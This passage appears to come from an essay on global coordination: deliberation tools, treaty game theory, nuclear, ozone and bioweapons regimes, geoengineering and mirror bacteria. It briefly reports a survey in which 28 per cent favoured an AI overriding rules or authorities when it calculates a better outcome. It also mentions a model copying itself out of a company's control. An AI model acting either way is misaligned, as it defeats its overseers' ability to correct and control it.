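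People's attention also limits scale. A model can summarise thousands of opinions, but participants still have to read the drafts, write criticisms and come back, as *Habermolt* (2026) notes. The paper proposes that AI representatives deliberate for them. This would save time, but people who had not followed the discussion would have less reason to change their minds or feel bound by the outcome.

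### Public input into AI systems

Some organisations have used similar methods to ask the public how AI should behave. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 US adults, whom Gelauff describes as a representative sample, used Polis to propose and vote on principles for a "constitution", a written list that a company uses to train a model.

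The experimenters trained one model on the public's principles and a similar one on Anthropic's. About half of the ideas in the two lists overlapped. Saffron Huang and colleagues reported in 2024 that the two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, while the public's model showed less social bias. Anthropic then added one principle from the experiment, on respect for people with disabilities, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. This changed a widely used product, but only slightly, and the company chose which principle to adopt.

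CIP's Global Dialogues cover many more countries. The *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, whereas CIP's annual review, *Democracy and AI*, reports six rounds with over 10,000 people. The lower participant count fits better with the size CIP has given for one round, about 1,000 people. In the index, 58 per cent of participants trusted AI chatbots more than they trusted their elected representatives. The index also found that 55 per cent trusted the chatbots, but only about 34 per cent trusted the companies that make them. According to the annual review, 28 per cent thought an AI system should override established rules or authorities if it calculated a better outcome.

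Governments could learn from these figures about problems that a company might prefer not to study. The index describes them as "actionable signals" for policymakers and developers, but it doesn't identify any rule or AI system that has changed as a result.

### Who takes part and what they agree on

The Global Dialogues try to match the world's population, although Prolific, the company that recruits the participants, filled places in hard-to-reach regions on a first-come, first-served basis. Most Polis conversations, by contrast, are open to anyone who hears about them. The largest in Gelauff's collection had 33,547 participants, but the left-wing German movement Aufstehen ran it to find out what its early supporters wanted, so a random sample of a few hundred Germans would be a far better guide to German opinion. vTaiwan's recent participants have mostly been educated people between 20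 and 40.

Open participation also makes manipulation easier. Polis usually recognises people by a cookie in their browser, so someone who deletes it can count as several participants. Bridging makes cheating harder, because extra votes from one side do little for a statement that the other side rejects. An organised group could get around this by having some of its accounts vote like the left for a while and others like the right, before they all support the same statement. According to *Gaming Consensus* (2026), X's defences against such tactics in Community Notes include software that looks for groups of accounts that rate together, and a waiting period in which X gathers more ratings for a note that has just qualified.

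Honest participants may still agree only on something bland. Suppose 95 per cent of each of two clusters agree that "AI should be safe", while 70 per cent of one cluster and 60 per cent of the other want governments to license the largest AI models. Multiplying the two clusters' approval rates gives the slogan a score of 0.90 and licensing a score of 0.42, although only licensing would place requirements on companies. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) therefore recommends looking for high approval on the issues that matter most in a discussion, rather than on any issue. Somebody then has to decide which issues matter, which gives the organiser or the software's designer more influence over the result.

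### From a statement to a promise

Suppose an honest worldwide Polis conversation found that 80 per cent of every cluster agreed that no country should spray aerosols into the upper atmosphere without consulting others. Publishing the result could help governments if they were in a coordination game. Each could see that the public in other countries supported restraint and that the other governments had seen the same result.

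But participants can agree with a statement without giving anything up. Many of Barrett and Dannenberg's players gave less than they had pledged when the threshold was uncertain, and clicking "agree" is weaker than a pledge because it doesn't commit anyone to a particular contribution. And if governments are in a prisoner's dilemma, they will still be tempted to spray after the result is published.

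Taiwan's legislature could respond to Uber's defiance with a larger fine, but no legislature has that power over a state that breaks its promise, so other states would have to find their own way to penalize it.

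## What makes an international agreement hold

No higher authority can compel a state to sign a treaty, and a state can usually leave one it has signed. A treaty that requires real sacrifice therefore has to be a self-enforcing agreement, meaning that no party gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

Coordination capacity is easier to judge when broken down into the jobs that an institution does:

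- It sets a focal rule, one clear rule that everybody expects everybody else to follow.
- It monitors whether they do.
- It settles disputes about what the rule means and who has broken it.
- It pays those who would lose by the rule.
- It deters defection, by making it costly to break the rule or stay outside it.
- It revises the rule as knowledge and technology change.

In a coordination game, a clear rule may be enough. Once a country has decided that cars keep to the left, few drivers gain by keeping to the right. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by cheating, so a clear rule and perfect monitoring would expose cheating but not prevent it unless payment or deterrence changed the incentive to cheat.

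### The smallest group that holds together

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) asked how many countries would sign a treaty that nobody could enforce. In the simplest version of the problem, all countries are alike. Restraint costs a country c and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of b. Since b is less than c, no country restrains itself alone.

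Suppose that k countries sign a treaty and choose whatever is best for them as a group. Each act of restraint costs the group c and brings its members kb, so they restrain themselves only if kb is at least c. The stable group is the smallest one that meets this condition. If c is 5 and b is 2, the stable group has three countries, because each act of restraint would bring two countries only 4 but would bring three countries 6.

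| Signatories | Each signatory gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

In this example, a treaty with three signatories holds. Each signatory gains 6 from the group's restraint and gives up 5 by restraining itself, for a net gain of 1. If one left, the other two would no longer find restraint worthwhile, and the one that left would get 0. An outsider gets 6 and would get only 3 by joining, so it stays out. A treaty with four signatories would shrink, because any of them could get 6 instead of 3 by leaving.

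Three countries sign the treaty, no matter how many exist. If there are a hundred countries and all of them show full restraint, each gets 200 − 5 = 195. Under the treaty, each of the three signatories gets 6 − 5 = 1, and each of the other ninety-seven countries gets 6.

If the hundred threatened to abandon restraint altogether when any country left, a country considering leaving would have little reason to believe them. It would get 198 if the others carried on without it, a gain of 3, and 0 if they carried out the threat. But each of the other ninety-nine would lose 193 by carrying it out, and the leaver would know that they could avoid this loss by agreeing to continue without it. Barrett makes this point in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, noting that states can and often do renegotiate.

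Cooperation is often hardest where countries have the most to gain from it. The stable group is larger when restraint brings smaller benefits. If b is only 0.06, 84 of the hundred countries sign, but even full restraint would be worth just 1 to each. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, found that 200 countries can sustain full cooperation on some problems, but on others even three cannot.

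Environmental agreements have 25 members on average, according to *Lecture Notes 3*, a University of Oslo teaching text. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) shows that coalitions can be large and grow over time if their members cooperate only partly. But a large membership is weak evidence that states have given up much. States also nearly always comply with their treaties, and Barrett mentions one possible explanation, that they may sign only what they would have been happy to do anyway.

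### Changing what it pays to join

Trade restrictions can turn the decision to join into a coordination game. Suppose ten countries have the same costs and benefits as before, and a treaty obliges every member to restrain itself. Joining costs a country 3, because its restraint costs it 5 and brings it 2 in benefits. Now suppose each member stops buying certain goods from outsiders, which costs each outsider 0.5. With five members, an outsider loses 2.5 in trade, which is less than the cost of joining, so it stays out. With seven members, it loses 3.5, so it joins, and the rest follow.

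The treaty still has to reach seven members. It could take effect only when enough countries have ratified it, so that early joiners risk nothing. The other difficulty is that trade restrictions also hurt the countries that impose them. If each restriction hurts a member as much as the outsider, a country needs eight other members rather than seven before it has reason to join. Members may then prefer to keep trading with the outsider.

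Paying countries to join a treaty is less useful when countries are alike. In the first example, a fourth country would have to be paid at least 3 to join the three-member treaty, and its restraint would be worth 2 to every other country. Two outsiders could each pay it 1.5 and gain 0.5 overall. But each would rather someone else paid, so the free-rider problem moves from restraint to payment. Payments are more useful when a treaty is worth much more to some countries than to others, because the countries that gain most have a reason to pay the others to join.

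A known threshold for disaster changes the result, even without payments or punishment. Suppose each of the ten countries loses 20 in a disaster unless at least eight restrain themselves. If exactly eight do, any one of them that stopped would save 5 but lose 2 in benefits and 20 in the disaster. The group is therefore stable, although the countries may fight over which two can stay out. If a single user of a technology is enough to cause the disaster, all ten must hold back. Each has good reason to do so if it believes the danger is real and expects the other nine to hold back, but one country that doubts either can cause the disaster for all of them.

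Three real regimes do the six jobs in very different ways.

| Job | Montreal Protocol | Nuclear non-proliferation | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focal rule | Dated cuts for listed chemicals | No new nuclear-armed states | A complete ban |
| Monitoring | Countries' reports, plus scientists' measurements of the air | International inspectors | Countries' own annual reports |
| Disputes | A committee of members | The inspectors' governing board, then the UN Security Council | Talks, then the Security Council |
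| Payment | A fund for poorer countries | Help with peaceful nuclear technology | Some help with peaceful biology |
| Deterrence | Trade restrictions | Possible UN sanctions | A possible UN investigation |
| Revision | A two-thirds vote can tighten existing cuts | Any amendment needs all five recognised nuclear powers | Amendments bind only the states that accept them |

### The Montreal Protocol

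The Montreal Protocol did all six jobs, and in 2009 it became the first UN treaty that every state had ratified. It was to take effect only when at least eleven countries, together responsible for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled, had ratified it. Members then had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and later stopped importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators.

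Barrett argues that other countries expected these restrictions to be enforced because of what he calls trade leakage. If members cut production while trading freely with non-members, factories would move to non-member countries, so members had their own reasons to close their markets. Under the treaty, members also threatened to restrict goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics, but they never needed to do so.

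Poorer countries had done little to damage the ozone layer, so punishing them for staying out of the Montreal Protocol would have seemed unfair. The treaty gave them ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 richer members agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, which has since paid out more than $4 billion to help them stop using ozone-depleting chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, once they had been promised money. Even so, Barrett thinks the fund mainly replaced the problem of getting rich countries to cut their own emissions with that of getting them to pay for cuts elsewhere.

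The treaty's rules for revision are less well known but also important. Members can tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the richer and the poorer countries. The new schedule then binds every member without another round of ratification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which each country may accept or refuse. These rules let members update the treaty as its expert panels gave new advice.

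The Montreal Protocol has no inspectors, and its members report their own figures. In 2018 scientists measuring the air found that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although countries had reported almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. Scientists could detect the cheating because the gas mixes into air that anybody can sample, whereas breeding a pathogen in a laboratory or training an AI model leaves no such trace.

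In the 1990s Russia said it could not meet its Montreal Protocol deadline for ending CFC production. The other members threatened, mostly by implication, to restrict its trade, and other governments paid to close its factories. Russia could accept this combination of threat and help without much loss of face, and production ended in 2000.

A well-written treaty cannot solve every prisoner's dilemma. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the late 1980s that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States far more than it cost, even if no other country acted. By that estimate, the largest producer did not face a prisoner's dilemma. Trade restrictions would be much harder to use against climate change than against CFCs, because almost everything that countries trade causes some emissions. A government would have to work out the emissions behind each imported product, which Barrett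 considers virtually impossible.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, rests on a bargain between unequal parties. Five states that already had nuclear weapons could keep them for the time being but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The others gave up the right to acquire them, and in return expected progress on disarmament and access to peaceful nuclear technology.

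The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses inspections and material accounting, together called safeguards, to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Before 1991, its inspectors normally visited only the sites that a government had declared. Iraq passed these inspections while secretly trying to enrich uranium, partly at Tuwaitha, the complex where inspectors were checking its declared material. The scale of the programme became clear only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the Security Council ordered far more intrusive searches.

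The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared sites and take dust or soil samples that may contain traces of secret nuclear work. The protocol is voluntary, so states that are hiding such work can decline it.

In North Korea's case, deterrence failed more than monitoring did. In 1992, IAEA chemists found that samples of the country's plutonium did not match its account of how much it had produced. North Korea then refused inspectors access to two suspected waste sites. In 2003 it announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows a state to withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

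In Iran, monitoring and deterrence have both broken down. Before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to the weapons-grade level of 90 per cent. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has warned that this could be enough for up to ten bombs, according to The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear ‘non-compliance’*. Nobody outside Iran has been able to verify where the uranium is since the bombing, and a second war began in February 2026.

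That September, 23 of the 35 members of the IAEA's board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, while China, Russia and Niger voted against. Sanctions are unlikely because China and Russia can veto them. In November the agency reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The agency's inspectors had visited the Bushehr power station in September but nowhere else. Six days after the report, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", as Murphy (2026) wrote in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

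Iran replies that air strikes have made safe access impossible, and that its attackers are using the disruption they caused as a pretext. This reply is self-serving, since Iran could at least account for the uranium, but part of it is hard to rebut because two governments did bomb sites under safeguards. Other states may now doubt that admitting inspectors will make them safer.

The treaty as a whole is also under strain. Its members review it about every five years, and the conference that ended on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to finish without an agreed text. Iran was the immediate cause. Negotiators had already removed the draft's reference to Iran's "non-compliance", its concern about North Korea and its call for Russia and the United States to negotiate new limits on their arsenals, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations*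 (2026). Members still could not all agree on the remaining sentence about Iran, which said that it must never develop nuclear weapons. The conference president acknowledged that he lacked the votes and did not put the draft forward, as Wan (2026) explains in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*.

Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that review conferences should not focus on regional disputes. Avoiding those disputes would remove one obstacle, but Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) describes a deeper one. The five recognised nuclear powers had language removed that called on them to begin disarmament talks. New START, the last treaty limiting the Russian and American arsenals, had expired in February without a replacement. Countries without nuclear weapons have kept their commitments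 for decades and are getting less and less in return. The disagreements remained in late November, when Khotcholava (2026) wrote *The fault lines that persist six months on*, and the next review is not due until 2031.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has still achieved much better results than its conferences have. NTI's *Risky Business* credits the treaty and related arrangements with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. Some of the credit belongs to American promises of protection, which left many countries that could have built a bomb with little need for one. India, Israel and Pakistan, which did want nuclear weapons, never joined the treaty.

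Many states were in something like a coordination game over nuclear weapons, in which each was willing to go without them if its neighbours did. Argentina and Brazil had long suspected each other, and in 1991 they set up a joint agency through which inspectors from each country check the other's nuclear sites. Inspection helped because neither country wanted to cheat, and it reassured each that it was not naive to trust the other.

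### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, clearly bans biological weapons but provides few means of checking or enforcing compliance. Members are supposed to submit annual reports on matters such as high-security laboratories, but many do not. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused or its ally may hold a veto.

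The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme showed how hard it was to detect violations of the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth, but the convention gave them no right to inspect the site.

A ban on biological weapons is much harder to verify than limits on nuclear weapons. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, but a few bacterial cells can grow into a large stock within days, and the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons. Negotiators worked on an inspection system from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. It argued that inspectors would probably miss a country determined to cheat, and that their visits would put companies' trade secrets and its own biodefence work at risk.

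Governments returned to verification of the Biological Weapons Convention in December 2022, when they created a working group to recommend measures on compliance, verification and other matters, according to a US statement in EIN Presswire's *The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference*. Three years later the group's chair, the Brazilian diplomat Frederico Meyer, called the "international situation" the biggest gap in the system and said, "Science evolves at the speed of light, while diplomats move very slowly" (Asianet Newsable, *Biggest gap in bioweapons governance is 'international situation'*). President Donald Trump had told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his administration would develop an AI system to verify the convention, which still had no inspectors in late 2026.

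The ban on biological weapons has some value. No government today admits to having such weapons or claims a right to them, so a state that wants them has to work in secret, which limits how many people it can employ and how openly it can test. Nobody can say how many states this has deterred, because nobody checks whether states comply.

The treaty banning chemical weapons, in force since 1997, created an inspectorate that now employs about 500 people and has overseen the destruction of every stockpile that members declared. In its November 2026 *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, the UK government nevertheless describes the ban as under more pressure than at any time since countries signed it. It accuses Russia of using a nerve agent in England in 2018 and riot-control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine. Britain is not a neutral source, but the Ukrainian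 case illustrates a general limit of verification, since inspectors can establish what happened but other states must still decide to punish it.

### From villages to the globe

Small communities often manage shared resources without much help from a state. *Governing the Commons* (1990), by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, examines how they do it. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let each family graze only as many cows on the common summer pasture as it could feed over the winter. The rule was easy to check, and it matched each family's use to the land it owned.

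Ostrom found eight features that long-lasting arrangements tended to share, and called them design principles:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and those who benefit more contribute more.
3. Most people whom the rules affect can help to change them.
4. Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and rise with repeated or serious offences.
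6. Users have quick, cheap ways to settle disputes.
7. Higher authorities respect the users' right to make their own rules.
8. In larger systems, small groups work within bigger ones.

In 2010, Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás reviewed 91 studies of these principles and found the principles well supported. They also split three of them in two. The second, for example, had combined rules that suit the place with a fair balance between what members contribute and what they receive, and a community can have one without the other. The reviewers preferred to treat the principles as conditions that improve the odds of success, not as strict requirements. The studies mostly compared existing communities, so they cannot rule out that groups whose members already trusted one another found it easier both to create good rules and to look after the resource.

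Ostrom and four colleagues asked in 1999 whether such lessons apply to the whole planet. They were hopeful but listed serious obstacles. Billions of people cannot meet to agree on rules, and they have less in common than villagers do. Change has sped up, states usually have to consent before a rule binds them, and there is only one planet to experiment on.

Barrett is more sceptical. He sees enforcement as the real difference between international and local commons, because a court can uphold a contract between villagers, while states have no such enforcer. Defenders of Ostrom can answer that many of her communities monitored and punished rule-breakers themselves and rarely went to court. But their members could not easily leave. A farmer who broke the rules in Törbel still had to live beside his neighbours, marry his children to theirs and ask them for help with the harvest.

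Several of the principles appear in the Montreal Protocol, whose members change their own rules and responded mildly at first when Russia failed to comply. The fifth principle, that penalties should start small, is the hardest to apply to a technology that can alter global systems. A small first penalty makes sense for a herder who grazes one cow too many, because the pasture recovers and the herder learns, but not for someone whose first offence is releasing a pathogen that kills millions. A regime for such a technology has to act on earlier and less harmful steps, such as building an unlicensed laboratory, when a warning can still help.

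### Tools for a crisis

Preventing every accident is too much to ask of any regime, so some also prepare states to respond together. The International Health Regulations, revised in 2005 after the SARS epidemic, oblige governments to assess a worrying outbreak within 48 hours. They must then answer four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
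- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours, even if it does not yet know what the disease is or how deadly it will be. The rule settles in advance how much evidence is enough, so officials don't have to argue about it while the disease spreads. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) credits this kind of deadline with creating common knowledge under uncertainty.

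The weakness of the International Health Regulations is that a country can lose trade by reporting an outbreak. When South African scientists reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, many countries banned flights from southern Africa within days. A government that expects similar bans has a reason to delay reporting. The regulations offer no compensation for lost trade, but they reduce the incentive to delay a little by letting WHO act on unofficial reports and ask the government to confirm them, so an outbreak may become known even if the government stays silent.

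After a nuclear reactor exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires prompt notice of any accident whose radiation might cross a border. The IAEA and the OECD's nuclear agency then developed a scale from 0 to 7 for rating nuclear events, with each level roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Chernobyl and Fukushima are rated 7, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States is rated 5.

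The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale gives ministers and regulators in different countries the same words for describing an event. It does not prescribe a response, and the country where the event happened decides the rating. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident at 4 and did not raise it to 7 until a month after the accident.

Mengesha proposes adapting these tools to AI. Companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file plans with a public registry before any crisis, stating what they would do in a given scenario and what would trigger that response. The registry could then find gaps, such as two plans that each rely on the other party to act first. Mengesha admits that AI incidents are harder to classify than radiation leaks. A model that has copied itself out of a company's control but done nothing further would have no obvious place on a scale from 0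 to 7.

### Where regimes keep failing

A consensus rule gives each member a veto, as it does at the NPT review conferences. Governments accept this because they fear being outvoted on something vital. The Montreal Protocol limits this risk by letting a majority decide how quickly to cut the use of chemicals, but only those that members have already agreed to control. Majority voting does not help much if the next stage has a veto, as the IAEA's board found when it referred Iran to the UN Security Council.

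Money is a less visible problem. One member of that board could not vote on Iran because it had not paid its dues. The Biological Weapons Convention's permanent office has only a handful of staff. The United States, long WHO's largest donor, says its withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026, according to Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026). The country has also rejected the latest amendments to the International Health Regulations.

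Few governments would sign a treaty they could never leave, but the right to withdraw lets a state use a treaty's benefits and leave once it no longer needs them. Some lawyers have suggested that a state leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) should have to return nuclear equipment it acquired as a member. That would make leaving less attractive, though someone would still have to enforce the return.

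Governments can move quickly after a shock, as they did after Chernobyl with a convention that covered only information sharing. They are slower when a treaty divides something valuable. WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but no country can sign it until they finish an annex on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines companies make from them. They missed their May 2026 deadline and asked for up to another year, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*. Two more weeks of talks ended that November without a final text. Poorer countries fear handing over samples and then getting vaccines last, as they did with COVID-19, so the delay is partly due to a dispute about who pays and who benefits.

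Dependence on great powers may be the hardest weakness to fix. In *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations* (Gosnell and Tavoni, 2017), groups of six bargained over how to divide a sum of money. In most groups, two "rich" players began with £30 each and four "poor" players with £10 each. Together they had to agree to keep no more than 60 per cent of the total, and this limit fell to 50, 40 and then 30 per cent if they took too long. In some groups, the rich, the poor or both could first make a side deal that capped their own demands.

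Side deals alone made no clear difference, but how the rich players used them seemed to matter more. In groups that settled early, the rich had capped their demands at 62 per cent of their starting money on average, compared with 73 per cent in the slower groups. The caps that the poor set for themselves did not differ significantly. The experiment did not assign how generous the rich players would be, so other differences between the groups may explain part of this. The split of the money also suggests that the rich players' choices mattered, because the two of them held 60 per cent of it and no deal was possible without them.

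Great powers have sometimes accepted this role. Chatham House recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to reach consensus before the 1985 review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, although nuclear arsenals were close to their Cold War peak. Both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, and the treaty let them keep their own weapons. It is much harder to persuade a great power to support a rule that binds it as tightly as everyone else, particularly on a technology in which it leads or hopes to lead.

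## Three technologies without a settled regime: solar geoengineering, mirror bacteria and advanced AI

No treaty restrains solar geoengineering, mirror bacteria or advanced AI as the Montreal Protocol restrains CFCs, but in each case scientists or developers have asked for limits before the worst harm they fear has happened. The three technologies differ in how far people share an understanding of the danger, whether people's values conflict, and whether any institution has the power to act. Comparing them gives some idea of which missing condition hinders governance most, although three cases are too few to prove it.

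### Solar geoengineering and the free driver

Volcanic eruptions have shown that aerosols cool the planet. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put roughly 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, and the Earth cooled by about half a degree Celsius over the next year or so. Climate models consistently project that continuous spraying would lower the average temperature. Their projections of regional rainfall are less consistent, and one brief eruption is a poor guide to what decades of spraying would do to crops or the ozone layer. Still, governments have a better shared understanding of this technology than of most new ones.

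Wake Smith, a former aviation executive who studies solar geoengineering, estimated in 2020 that a programme would cost about $18 billion a year for each degree of cooling. Several dozen governments could afford that, although far fewer could build the aircraft needed.

If solar geoengineering costs almost nothing, the country that wants the most cooling can set the temperature for all the others. In 2015 the economist Martin Weitzman called this the free-driver problem. It is the opposite of economists' usual worry, the free rider, who leaves others to pay for something that benefits everyone.

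Suppose three countries agree on every physical fact. Country A is cold and wants no cooling, B wants half a degree of cooling, and C is hot and wants one and a half degrees. Each country's loss is the square of the gap between the cooling it wants and the cooling it gets.

| Cooling | A's loss | B's loss | C's loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 degrees | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 1.25 |
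| 1.5 degrees | 2.25 | 1 | 0 | 3.25 |

If B sprays enough to cool the planet by half a degree, C will add another full degree of cooling. The three countries' combined losses are then greater than if nobody had sprayed. This happens because the countries want different temperatures, not because any of them has made a mistake. In the unilateralist's curse, by contrast, a country goes ahead mistakenly because its estimate is more optimistic than the others'. Pooling information could bring those estimates together, but it wouldn't change the losses in this table.

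Weitzman's remedy was a vote requiring a carefully chosen majority. If each degree of excess cooling does a country twice as much harm as each degree of shortfall, a slight increase in cooling brings a gain of 1 to each country that wants more and a loss of 2 to each country that wants less. The increase is worthwhile overall only if the first group is more than twice as large as the second, so it should need a two-thirds majority. However, C can lose the vote and spray anyway.

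The model probably exaggerates what a single country could do. Spraying would require regular flights for decades, so other states would notice and could impose sanctions or threaten the aircraft. The political scientist Joshua Horton argued on similar grounds in 2011 that fears of countries acting alone were largely unfounded. A poor, hot country may want cooling most but would be least able to resist such pressure. The free-driver problem is therefore most serious if a great power, which could resist the pressure, comes to want a lot of cooling.

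### A dispute over whether to study it

Governments have twice failed to agree even on gathering information about geoengineering. At the UN Environment Assembly in Nairobi in March 2019, Switzerland and several partners proposed that the UN assess geoengineering methods and their governance. The United States and Saudi Arabia were among the opponents, and delegates disagreed about whether the text should call for precaution and whether the IPCC should do the work instead. Switzerland withdrew the proposal. In February 2024, it made a narrower proposal for a group of experts on solar geoengineering. African governments and several others wanted the text to point towards a ban on use, which other governments would not accept, and Switzerland withdrew this proposal too.

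An expert review of solar geoengineering was the obvious first step if shared understanding has to come first. But some delegates feared that studying the technology would make it seem acceptable, and others did not want a UN review to lead to restrictions. They could not build a fuller shared understanding of the technology because they disagreed about whether anyone should ever use it.

The political scientist Frank Biermann and colleagues proposed an international non-use agreement on solar geoengineering in 2022, and hundreds of academics have signed a letter supporting it. Governments would promise not to fund the technology, allow outdoor experiments, grant patents on it, use it, or support it in international bodies. One of the main reasons Biermann and his colleagues give is that no existing institution could control the technology fairly and effectively. They apply the common claim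 about preconditions to a single technology and conclude that people should leave it alone if they cannot govern it.

In 2023, more than 100 scientists signed a letter supporting research, so that any future decision would rest on better evidence. Edward Parson, who wrote the history of the ozone panels, and four colleagues published a reply to the non-use proposal the following year. A non-use agreement might bind only the governments that would have been careful anyway, and leave them knowing less if another country started spraying. Supporters of the agreement can answer that "none" is a much easier rule to agree on than any particular temperature, which is true, but C would still have a reason to break it.

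Private companies have begun working on solar geoengineering without waiting for an agreement. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, released balloons containing sulphur dioxide in Mexico in 2022 and sells "cooling credits" to customers. The amounts are far too small to affect the climate, but Mexico's government responded by announcing a ban. Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company developing its own reflective particle, raised $60 million in October 2025. It says it would spray only for governments. Its investors will profit only if a government buys, so they now have a financial interest in the technology being used.

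Tennessee banned geoengineering in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana did so in 2025. Many supporters of these laws believed in "chemtrails", the false theory that the trails behind ordinary aircraft are chemicals sprayed in secret. A legislature can evidently restrict a technology without understanding it, but a ban in Florida cannot stop particles released elsewhere from drifting into the state.

No international body regulates solar geoengineering. In 2010 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity called on governments to avoid large-scale geoengineering until there was adequate science and regulation. Their decision is not binding, and the United States has never joined the convention.

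### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses almost exclusively one form of each. For example, cells build their proteins from left-handed amino acids, and their DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one or yet knows how to.

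Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules. A receptor that fits part of an ordinary bacterium would usually fit the mirror version as badly as a left-hand glove fits a right hand. Immune cells also cut up an invader's proteins and use the pieces to organise a targeted response, but the cutting enzymes would mostly fail on mirror proteins. A mirror bacterium that found enough food inside a human body might therefore multiply with little resistance, and the same could happen in other animals and in plants. Viruses that attack ordinary bacteria probably could not infect mirror bacteria, which might therefore spread through soil and water with few natural enemies.

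These are predictions from known biology. Mirror bacteria might grow too slowly to do much harm, since most of the food around them would have the wrong handedness. Nobody can safely test this by releasing them. The case for restraint depends on the size of the possible loss and on people's inability to remove the bacteria from the environment once released.

In December 2024, 38 scientists described the danger of mirror bacteria in *Science* and in a technical report of about 300 pages. One of them, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project. The scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody create one unless strong evidence showed it would be safe, and that funders refuse to support the attempt. They did not object to making individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and may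 be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

Other scientists took up the recommendation within months. In February 2025, many participants at a meeting held fifty years after the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA signed a statement against creating mirror life. Researchers discussed the subject at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June and in Manchester in September. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium that year. The remaining dispute is mostly about how much of the research leading up to mirror life to restrict. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image enzymes, has defended work on mirror molecules as separate from work on mirror organisms.

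Collingridge would have expected less understanding at this stage. The scientists could see this danger early because it follows from what a mirror bacterium is made of, whereas smog depended on how millions of people would use cars. Acting on it also required little sacrifice. Few laboratories could pursue the goal, little money depended on it, no company had a product to defend, and almost everyone who had to hold back could keep the research they valued most. A mirror bacterium would also make a poor weapon, since it would threaten the country that released it.

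In Keohane's terms, this is closer to harmony than to cooperation, so the speed of the agreement is weak evidence about harder cases. It is also unclear how long the agreement would last if building cells became easy. If 100 laboratories could make a mirror bacterium and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of deciding that the danger was exaggerated, there would be about a 63 per cent chance that at least one went ahead, an example of the unilateralist's curse.

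The present restraint on creating mirror bacteria works partly because the work would be expensive, which gives funders considerable control. It has little legal backing, and the Biological Weapons Convention does not stop a researcher with peaceful intentions. In January 2026, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* noted in its annual Doomsday Clock statement that governments had no international plan for mirror life.

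### AI at the United Nations

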